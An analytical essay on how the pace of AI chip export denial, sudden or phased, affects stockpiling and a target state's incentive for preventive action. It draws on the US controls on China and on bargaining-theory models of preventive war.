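# Sudden or gradual chip denial: stockpiling and the incentive to act before it is too late

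## What chip denial cuts off, and when the cut is felt

Chip denial means refusing to let a state have the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence. It can cover finished chips, their components, the machines that make them, and the rental of chips located in another country. The states that control the supply and impose the denial are the coalition, and the state they deny is the target. Since October 2022 the United States has denied China its most advanced AI chips, and Japan and the Netherlands have matched some of the US limits on chipmaking machines.

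A coalition can cut off a target's chip supply all at once with little or no notice (an abrupt tightening), or it can announce the cut in advance or impose it in steps (a phased tightening). A phased tightening gives the target time to buy chips before the cut takes full effect. Does that time ease or sharpen the target's sense that it must act now or never? Which pace suits a coalition that wants to hold the target to a temporary pause, meaning a halt in training the most capable AI models that ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met?

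### What goes into an accelerator

The chips at issue are accelerators, which are built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend. A state's compute is the amount of calculation its installed accelerators can do. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI chip industry.

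An accelerator has two main parts. The processor die (or logic die) is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that hold the data the processor works on. Both sit on a silicon base and are connected by thousands of short wires. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators join two large dies to eight stacks of HBM.

The memory matters as much as the processor, because a processor does nothing while it waits for data. A company that can make processor dies but cannot get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore has no competitive accelerator to sell. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a Washington think tank's guide to the US rules, compares ordinary memory to a warehouse across town from the factory and HBM to one built directly above the factory floor, and puts the gain in speed at more than 130-fold. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's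 Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia accelerator.

Making chips requires tools that print circuits onto silicon wafers, etch them, add layers and inspect the result. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China has none. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, instead uses an older type of machine and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and costs more.

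At almost every stage a few firms hold most of the market. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea had 53 and 38 per cent of the HBM market in 2023, and Micron of the United States had the rest. ASML of the Netherlands leads in chip-printing machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan make much of the other equipment. Two American firms and Siemens lead in chip-design software, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates Nvidia's dies. China's own accelerators have also relied on some of these firms. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research company TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and found dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

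### How a few suppliers can refuse a whole country

The United States blocks chip sales through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, requires a licence for a given product and states that it will normally refuse one. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls beyond American exporters by applying US law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix make their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with American machines, so the US government can forbid them to sell it to China. In 2020 it used the same rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

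The United States prefers that allies write their own export controls on chipmaking tools, and it exempts firms in countries that adopt equivalent ones. A coalition's cutoff is therefore not complete until its slowest member acts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), reports that matching controls in Japan and the Netherlands often arrive six months late or never, and that Chinese companies rush-order years' worth of equipment in the meantime.

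Even a complete cut-off leaves the target with some compute. The accelerators it has already installed keep running, because denial only blocks new supply. Smugglers bring in some more chips, and the target can make its own, though for China this is still a small source. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and some of that output depends on foreign memory bought before the rules changed.

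### Why a pause might need chip denial

Suppose several states agree to halt frontier training (the training of the most capable models) until they have safety tests they all trust, and one capable state declines to join. The holdout gains on the others every month, and their governments will find the pause harder to defend at home. They can try to persuade, pay or threaten the holdout, or withhold something it needs. Ideas and skilled people cross borders easily, and anyone can copy data. But accelerators are physical objects that few firms can make and that frontier training needs in great numbers, so they are the input a coalition could most plausibly withhold without using force. However, a state with a large installed stock can keep training for some time after the last delivery, so denial alone slows a holdout more than it stops one.

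No US step so far was meant to bring about a pause. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, lists China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance as its reasons. Those concerns have no natural end date. China's behaviour since 2022 is therefore evidence of how a target responds to denial it expects to last, and can be applied to a temporary cut-off only with some care.

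### The US steps from 2022 to 2026

In that rule, the Bureau describes the first three of these steps. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, by ITIF, another Washington think tank, describes the 2025 reversal.

- 7 October 2022: restrictions on advanced accelerators for China, and on the tools and parts for making them.
- October 2023: new performance thresholds, which take in accelerators that Nvidia had redesigned to fall below the old ones.
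- 2 December 2024: restrictions on HBM more advanced than its second generation, HBM2, and on more chipmaking tools.
- 9 April 2025: a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed to comply with the 2023 thresholds; reversed in July, with licences from August.
- December 2025: permission to sell China the more powerful H200, under licence.
- 19 November 2026: a licence requirement aimed at data centres that give Chinese companies remote use of accelerators.

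These are legal dates, and supply does not always follow them, as the H200 shows. The Bureau's licence entries for December 2025 to May 2026 are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in a single quarter, but stopped shipping them in November although it still had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its interim chief executive did not explain the halt.

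### Four dates

Arguments about whether a restriction was sudden tend to conflate four dates: the day the target sees the first credible sign that a restriction is coming, the day the coalition announces it, the day it takes legal effect, and the day the target has less compute than it would otherwise have had. The notice period runs from the first credible sign to legal effect, and the time to bite runs from legal effect to the compute shortfall. The target can lengthen the time to bite by stockpiling during the notice period.

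The HBM restriction shows how far apart these dates can be. The Bureau announced it on 2 December 2024, made it effective the same day and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. That was four weeks' formal notice, but Reuters had reported in late July that HBM was a likely target, and CSIS dates "massive" Chinese stockpiling from early August. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reports that Huawei, Baidu and others had already been buying more of Samsung's HBM since the beginning of that year. In February, CXMT, China's main memory maker, reportedly began buying equipment to produce its own HBM, shortly after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target.

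The notice period was about five months counting from the press report, and more than ten counting from the commentators. The right count depends on what the target finds credible. This makes surprise harder for a coalition, because the target could have believed the commentators in February 2024, when no government had announced anything.

The gap between the law and its effect was wider here. Huawei kept building accelerators from stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) throughout 2025. In September, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year, while Epoch AI later estimated that it would run out in 2026. If the effect is dated from when the stockpile runs out, it came between one and two years after the law.

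The loss begins before the stockpile is empty, though, so the fourth date is better thought of as a period in which the loss starts small and grows. Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could have made about 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 if it had enough memory for every die, compared with the 805,000 they expected it to make. If Samsung would have kept selling without the rule, which seems likely given how eagerly it sold before the deadline, then the rule was already reducing China's compute in 2025, while there was still memory in stock. Huawei has also changed its designs. One version of its Ascend 950, in mass production since early 2026, probably uses slower, more ordinary memory, which Epoch AI attributes to the HBM shortage.

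The rule also exempted HBM already fixed to a processor, which softened its effect on China as a whole. Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which had better memory than Huawei could legally buy, and Chinese AI companies kept that source of new compute until April 2025.

The H20 restriction took legal effect abruptly and quickly stopped supply. Nvidia disclosed that the government told it of the licence requirement on 9 April 2025 and told it five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Buyers awaiting delivery could only hope for a licence. This restriction, too, had been discussed beforehand. CSIS's report on the December 2024 rule mentioned an Epoch AI researcher's recommendation that Washington prohibit the H20. As with HBM, this raises the question of whether Chinese buyers should have taken such discussion as a credible sign.

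Remote access follows the opposite pattern to HBM, because the rule was a long time coming but could reduce compute immediately. Judging by its title, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the rule before it appeared. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau filed it, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. A company that rents its compute has no chips to stockpile. With advance notice, it can at most run its largest training jobs early, and if the service stops, it loses that compute the same day.

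Restrictions on chipmaking tools take the longest to have an effect. Machines already installed in a factory keep working, and the coalition cannot take them back, so a tool restriction prevents later expansion. SMIC was producing fairly advanced 7-nanometre-class chips by July 2022, before the first US step in the list, and it continued to do so afterwards, but the restrictions limited its growth. CSIS reported that SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of such wafers a month and was stuck in the low tens of thousands. Turning wafers into finished products adds a further delay, and Epoch AI allows five months between the start of work on an HBM wafer and the completed accelerator.

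Even if a coalition cut off everything on one day, the target would feel the losses in stages. It would lose rented compute first. New accelerators would stop arriving once shipments in transit and dealers' stocks ran out, and the target's own production would shrink as it used up its stored components. Some years after that, it would feel the lack of the factories it could no longer equip. The target would know from the first day that these later losses were coming.

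## When a worsening position makes it rational to act now

A target that expects to lose ground must decide whether to act before the loss or accept it. Political scientists have studied this decision mostly as a cause of war, and they call the reason for acting early the preventive motive. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), traces it to leaders who see their state's military power declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. In chip denial, the coalition is the rising side and the target is the declining one. The target may still be growing stronger in absolute terms, because the motive depends only on relative power.

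### Prevention and other reasons to strike

A state can have other reasons to strike early. Pre-emption means striking first because it expects an attack within hours or days. *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) describes pre-emptors as states that do not want war but see no way to avoid it. A state with a preventive motive wants war now because it expects a worse war or worse terms later. Retaliation is a response to harm that another state has already done. Opportunism means taking something because it happens to be easy to take.

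These motives differ in whether the state would still act if it expected the balance of power to stay the same. A state that is retaliating, seizing an opportunity or expecting an imminent attack would still act, but a state moved only by the preventive motive would not. The pace of a chip cut-off most directly affects the preventive motive, because it determines when and how fast the target declines. Anger at being denied chips at all is probably much the same whether the target gets a year's notice or a week's.

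The terms "preventive" and "pre-emptive" are easy to mix up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive" war in the period before one state develops superintelligent AI, but the war it describes is preventive by Levy's definition.

A.J.P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself. Both can be right if the motive is common but leads to war only in combination with other causes. In 1914, German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria deal with Serbia as it wished.

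### Why a promise of restraint fails

War destroys things, so there is always some division of whatever is in dispute that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why a declining state might still reject such a division, even with a promise of decent treatment later. The rising state cannot make that promise binding, which is known as the commitment problem. No court or police force stands above states to enforce the promise, and both sides know in advance that the rising state will gain by demanding more once it is stronger.

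Fearon's account does not require either side to be mistaken or malicious. He assumes that both sides agree about the balance of power and understand each other's aims perfectly. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. An Iraq that controlled the Gulf's oil would never have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on that oil. In 1914, Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

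The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later, whatever the odds, its rival could not use its new strength to extract more concessions, and the declining state would have no reason to strike early. But both states know that once the rival is stronger, the declining state will do better by giving in than by fighting.

A coalition that withholds chips has difficulty reassuring the target. Even if it sincerely promises not to exploit its lead, the target will still wonder what would make it keep that promise in five years, under other leaders.

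### How large a shift leads to war

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives a condition under which this problem ends in war. In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits year after year, and neither can commit to a future division. Each can use force to secure an expected share permanently, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the share each could secure changes over time. War is one such use of force. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, civil wars, and politicians who entrench a policy in the bureaucracy before their opponents take office. A blockade or the seizure of an island could also fit, provided that it secures something lasting.

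The same logic applies to pre-emption. A state that keeps negotiating when it could have attacked gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Prevention and pre-emption stem from different fears, but in Powell's analysis large, rapid shifts of power cause war in both cases.

Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), proved that slow shifts can also be enough if they persist. One line of reasoning yields both his condition and Powell's. It needs three quantities:

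- p is the coalition's chance of winning a war. It is p₀ today and pₖ in year k.
- d is the share of the benefits that war destroys, in every year from then on.
- δ is the yearly discount factor, the present worth of a benefit that arrives a year from now. At δ = 0.95, next year's benefits count for 95 per cent of this year's.

Let each year's benefits be worth 1. If the target fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p₀ and keeps the share of the benefits that survives the war, 1 − d. On average it gets (1 − p₀)(1 − d) a year.

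Suppose the target stays at peace until year k. Before then, it can get at most everything, which is worth 1 a year. From year k, the coalition could fight and expect pₖ(1 − d) a year, so it will accept no settlement that gives it less. That leaves the target at most 1 − pₖ(1 − d) a year. The value of these later years is discounted by the factor δᵏ, so peace before and after year k is worth at most as much to the target as a steady 1 − δᵏpₖ(1 − d) a year.

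Fighting now is therefore better for the target than the best peace it could be sure of if

(1 − p₀)(1 − d) > 1 − δᵏpₖ(1 − d).

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives Krainin's test:

**δᵏ × pₖ − p₀ > d / (1 − d)**

We call the left side the score and the right side the threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold for any future year k, no credible offer from the coalition will keep the peace until that year.

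Under Powell's own condition, war follows if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than both sides together save by not fighting. Putting the payoffs of war into this condition gives the inequality above with k = 1, so Powell's test covers one year of decline, while Krainin's covers the decline for as long as it continues.

### One shift at different speeds

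Suppose the coalition's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), and δ is 0.95. The threshold is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table shows today's score if the rise takes one, four or five years, in equal yearly steps.

| Length of the rise | Score | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.365 | Yes |
| 4 years | 0.95⁴ × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.270 | Yes |
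| 5 years | 0.95⁵ × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.242 | No |

Powell's test scores each year separately, so it does not detect the danger in the four-year rise. In the first year p rises only from 0.3 to 0.4, which scores 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.08, and each later year scores less. No single step is worth a war, but the four together are, and the target can see all of them from the start.

The target ends up equally weak whether the rise takes four years or five. The slower rise makes a difference only because the weak years lie further off, so the target discounts them more. Delay therefore reassures a patient target less. At δ = 0.99 the same rise could take 23 years and still pass the test, while at δ = 0.90 it could take no more than two. The relevant δ may be higher than everyday financial decisions suggest, since Levy cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains.

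The result is even more sensitive to how much war destroys. If war destroys 30 per cent of the benefits instead of 20, the threshold rises to 0.43 and even the one-year jump falls below it. If war destroys half or more, the threshold is at least 1, which no score can reach. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy that much. For such states, limited uses of force, which destroy less, are more likely to pass the test than general war.

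The target in the example starts with a 70 per cent chance of winning, but the formula does not require it to be the favourite. For a target that has a 40 per cent chance now and expects to have no chance within a year, the formula gives 0.95 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.35, which is also above the threshold. However, the formula uses the same d for every war, and a weak state that attacks a strong one can expect heavier losses. Levy observes that weaker states rarely choose preventive war against stronger adversaries whose lead is growing, but names Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

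### When the window closes

A passing score means that peace cannot last through the decline. The score alone does not show when peace will end, which depends as much on the shape of the decline as on its size.

In the four-year rise, the score is 0.270 today. After a year of waiting, p is 0.4 and three years of the rise remain, so the best score is 0.95³ × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.200. This is below the threshold, so by then there is a settlement that both sides could accept. Force is worthwhile for the target this year but not next year. The target's window is therefore closing in the strict sense, which gives it a now-or-never incentive.

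Suppose instead that p stays at 0.3 for three years and jumps to 0.7 in the fourth. Today's score is still 0.270, but the target loses nothing by waiting until year three, when it will be as strong as it is now, and in the meantime both sides enjoy benefits that a war would have destroyed. Its incentive to strike becomes urgent only just before the jump, when the score reaches 0.365. A steady decline thus gives the target a reason to act at once, while a postponed drop gives it some years to look for an alternative to war but a stronger incentive to strike at the end. For a coalition, when the target's power begins to fall may matter more than when the coalition announces the cut.

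Even for a state that does not discount the future, a ten-point rise in a single year, like each step of the four-year rise, passes the one-year test only if war destroys less than about 9 per cent of the benefits. Few wars between great powers have destroyed so little. So unless power often jumped by much more than ten points in a year, the preventive motive probably came mostly from declines that leaders expected to continue for years. Levy notes that German military leaders in 1914 feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win a war on two fronts.

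### Peace needs generous terms

A score below the threshold does not guarantee peace. The test assumes that the coalition offers the target the best terms it credibly can, but the coalition may not do so.

In the five-year rise, which narrowly fails the test, the coalition would have to let the target have 97 per cent of everything in dispute for five years. After that it could take 56 per cent a year, the share it could then expect from fighting. A coalition that has just cut off a rival's chips to restrain it is unlikely to concede so much on everything else.

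In Fearon's model, the rising side bargains harder. It makes every demand and, once it is stronger, leaves the declining side no more than fighting would. (Fearon also treats the losses from war as a one-time amount rather than a yearly share, so his formula looks different.) Suppose the coalition bargains this way during the five-year rise. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to the target. If the target waits, it can expect at most all of the first year's benefits and then 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.496 a year, which together are worth about 0.52 a year, so it fights. The same decline can therefore end in peace or war, depending on how hard the coalition bargains.

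### If both sides can see the shift coming

The test assumes that both sides know how p will change. But a coalition that knew this would also know which measures would provoke an attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a similar argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If rivals can fully observe a military investment before it takes effect, a state will not make an investment that would provoke an attack, so the dangerous shift never begins and there is no preventive war over it.

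By the same reasoning, a coalition would not impose a chip cut-off that it knew would bring war. If a cut-off did bring war, the likely cause would be that the coalition underestimated how much the target stood to lose, or that the target overestimated it. Such errors seem quite possible, because nobody has a good measure of how much accelerators add to military power, and secret programmes on either side would make the estimates worse.

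Uncertainty can also favour peace. In *Powell* and Krainin, the two sides divide a fixed stream, so whatever one gains the other loses. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's, and that can adopt limited containment short of war. Containment leaves the rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be enough to keep the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. A coalition may therefore reduce the risk of war by giving a believable and limited reason for its cut-off.

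### Bargaining over power itself

A more basic objection is that the rising state could give up some of the future strength that causes the problem. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) takes a two-period model of the commitment problem and lets the two sides trade the resources that decide who would win a war, as well as the territory they are disputing. He proves that war never happens in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state does not have to promise future restraint, because once it has given up resources it will lack the strength to demand more.

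States have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century, France limited its fleet to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fast enough to alarm Britain, and four other powers accepted limits that required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux adds that such bargains are probably more common than they appear in the historical record, because a state that foresees trouble may never build the ships.

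Accelerators seem well suited to a bargain of this kind because they are countable and a coalition can sell more or fewer of them. In principle, the coalition could adjust the supply to keep the target's decline below the threshold. It could also limit its own stock.

Chadefaux gives several reasons why such bargains fail, and some of them apply to chips. Power may come only in large units, as with a first nuclear weapon, so that no concession is the right size. If a certain amount of compute gave one side a decisive AI system, a few more accelerators for the other side would not restore the balance. Third parties can also make a bargain harder, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival is weaker against the rest. Concessions of power are also unpopular at home. The Japanese army and many right-wing politicians regarded Prime Minister Hamaguchi's signing of a naval agreement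 in London as treason, and in 1930 an assassin tried to kill him.

The bargain can also fail when the resources are valuable in themselves and the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. Accelerators earn money as well as adding to military strength, so a coalition that gave some up would lose income immediately. Chadefaux suggests, on intuition, that autocratic leaders are more patient than democratic ones, and that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would therefore be the most dangerous pair. China facing an American-led coalition would fit that description fairly well. But he also notes that a government's patience is hard to observe, so the suggestion remains untested.

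### If force does not settle the matter

In the model, a war ends the dispute for good and the winner keeps everything that survives, but real uses of force often settle much less. Levy notes that if the adversary can rebuild within a few years, a limited strike may gain too little to be worth the risk. If the target of chip denial destroyed some of the coalition's data centres, the coalition might soon build new ones, and the target would still have no supplier of accelerators. The case for using force early is weaker when force does less to stop the decline, regardless of the score.

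A state can also have reason to act early even if it does not expect to decline. Powell distinguishes the case in which a state can deter its rival indefinitely but finds the expense unbearable. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, though he thought deterrence could succeed. A target that expected to spend heavily for decades just to keep level with the coalition could reason the same way, and a gentler schedule of restrictions would do little to change its mind.

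The model also gives the target only two choices each year, to fight or to settle. Levy lists others: building up its own arms, finding allies, reviving its economy, or seeking an accommodation with the rival. A rapid shift leaves less time for any of these, which makes force more likely. A slower shift therefore has a benefit that the formula leaves out, but only if the target can use the time to improve its position. Otherwise, a slow decline is easier to accept than a fast one only because the target discounts later losses.

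## Whether losing access to chips creates such a position

The models of preventive war start from a state that already knows it is losing power. Whether chip denial puts a target in that position is a further question, and so is whether the target could do anything useful about it. The argument that denial creates a now-or-never incentive rests on five premises about the target's leaders:

1. They expect AI to give the leading state a large and lasting advantage.
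2. They expect the denial to last.
3. They expect their own country's chips to come too late to make up for it.
4. They see some action they could take now that would improve their position.
5. They expect that action to be harder later.

If any of these premises is false, the target may still resent the cut-off or retaliate for it, but it has no reason to hurry. The premises are about what leaders believe, so leaders can also act when those beliefs are wrong.

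Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make a version of this argument about China in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they would have an extra reason to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present this as a risk rather than a forecast, and they expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan.

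### A large and lasting advantage from AI

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from the United States, but the argument works only if Chinese leaders believe it too. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, said that neither the United States nor China could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage in AI, and officials under President Biden spoke in similar terms. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi Jinping expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a range of tasks) any time soon. Beijing may think the Americans are exaggerating, since it seems to put more effort into using AI in robotics and other applications than into reaching general intelligence. A government that sees AI as one useful industrial technology among several would lose some growth if it were cut off from chips, but it would not have to act right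 away.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think, however, that faster progress in American laboratories could change Beijing's mind. A pause enforced by chip denial would be further evidence of AI's importance, since the coalition's governments would hardly halt their own frontier training and confront a major power over an ordinary technology. Doubts about what Beijing believed in 2025 therefore matter less in the case of a pause.

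The advantage also might not last. In August 2025, after almost three years of those controls, Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones. If a state with few chips can match each advance within months, nobody gains a lasting lead from having more of them. The usual reply is that a state also needs chips to run a model once it has been trained. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that if powerful AI comes soon, the controls could limit China's ability to use it at scale. A target could then have a model nearly as good as the coalition's but run far fewer copies of it.

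### Expecting the denial to last

The political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) argues in *When Trade Leads to War* that leaders' expectations about future trade are central to whether trade leads to war. Trade makes a state richer and so, in time, stronger, but also vulnerable to anyone who can cut the trade off. Leaders accept that vulnerability as long as they expect trade to continue, as Japan's did from 1880 to 1930 and China's have since 1980. If they come to expect restrictions, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide that they need force to secure what they used to buy.

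In this theory, a state's choice depends more on the trade it expects than on the trade it has now. A state that can still buy all the chips it wants may have a strong motive to act if it expects to lose its supply next year, while a state under a complete embargo may be patient if it expects the embargo to end.

Copeland applied the theory to chips in August 2022, about six weeks before the October controls on advanced accelerators. He wrote that if Chinese officials suspected Washington might cut off their access to Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take Taiwan at once to avoid long-term decline. He recommended assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, even if it could not have the Dutch machines that make them.

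Washington soon cut off the most advanced of those chips, and China has not invaded Taiwan in the four years since. This is only a weak test of the theory, because China could still import most other kinds of chip. But Chinese leaders had expected trouble for years before 2022. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, reports that Xi complained in 2018 that others controlled China's core technologies, and in 2020 called for making foreign supply chains depend more on China, to deter anyone who might cut it off. Xi thus responded to poor expectations by building up industry and counter-leverage. That is consistent with Copeland's theory, which holds only that leaders may turn to force and does not specify when they will.

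Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise a different objection in *An Economic Theory of War*, that Copeland does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. This makes it too easy to infer after a war that the attacker must have been pessimistic. They propose that such pessimism can arise because a dominant state cannot commit itself not to exploit its economic position.

In their model, a weaker state invests, and a stronger state that controls its access to resources then takes part of the proceeds. The weaker state foresees this and invests too little. The winner of a war would be free to invest the full amount. In the simplest version, which has two periods, peace holds only if

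**δ × (W − P) ≤ (1 + δ) × c**

W is the net output of the second period after a war, P is the two sides' combined net output after peace, c is their combined cost of war per period, and δ is still the discount factor. At δ = 0.95, war follows if the stronger side's interference wastes more than about twice what a period of war would cost.

Under this condition, the weaker state might fight even while its power was rising, because peace on the stronger state's terms wastes so much of what it could produce. If chip denial creates this kind of motive, spreading the denial over several years would do little to remove it.

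The theory also implies that a weaker state should be most pessimistic when it has a small economic sphere of its own and no institution penalizes the stronger state for singling it out. The US chip controls single out China by design. On this view, Chinese leaders have good reason to expect denial to last, whatever any one administration promises.

The record since 2025 gives a target of chip restrictions some reason to expect them to ease. The political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025 and moved to case-by-case licensing of the H200 chip in January 2026. A target that has seen such reversals can hope for another, which is a reason to wait. It has also learned that restored supply may be cut off again, so it would be unwise to stop building its own chips.

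### Whether Chinese chips will come in time

At the end of 2026 China makes accelerators in large numbers, but they are weak and short of memory. Epoch AI measures the compute of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an accelerator from 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. Its median estimates for Huawei, China's leading designer, and for Nvidia are these:

| Output in the year | Huawei | Nvidia |
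|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2030, optimistic case for Chinese memory | 12–18 million | no estimate |

Huawei's output hardly grows between the first two rows because its stock of foreign memory runs out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and half of the total will use slower, ordinary memory.

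China is starting to make HBM, but progress is slow. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. Citing Reuters, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that by late October the company planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that a month later no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

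Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the chip less than a third of the arithmetic per dollar of Nvidia's B300. At the new price, the chip provides about a sixth.

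China is further along in making older chip-printing machines than more advanced ones. It has begun producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the older type that SMIC relies on, and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to a July report, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). A Shanghai start-up has shown a light source, made with mostly Chinese parts, for the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of such a machine. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

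The laboratories' experience with domestic chips is mixed too. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to unstable and poorly documented software. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years but to manage with Chinese ones, at extra cost, when they must.

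Whether China's own chip factories come too late depends on when it needs the chips. ICLE treats this as the central question about the controls. In March 2025 it contrasted those who expected transformative AI within two or three years, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with those who thought it might take a decade or more, by which time China would probably have built its own chip industry. On the shorter forecast, transformative AI would arrive by March 2027 or March 2028, when Huawei, using only Chinese memory, would still produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. On the longer one, it would arrive in 2035 or later, well beyond the period that useful estimates cover. A Chinese leader who expects slow progress in AI can therefore accept a cut-off that would alarm one who expects fast progress.

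Even on the longer forecast, the gap may keep growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand for compute is growing exponentially. But a target may not need to match the coalition's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is on the scale of a frontier training run. So although China's own chips are too late for it to keep up with American compute, it can probably go on training large models. That might be enough for a time during a pause, when the coalition's laboratories had stopped training. The coalition would still be adding accelerators, though, and the target could expect to fall far behind when the pause ended.

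### What the target could do now

A target that accepted all of this would still need an action that could help it. It has three main kinds to choose from, and they pose very different risks to everyone else.

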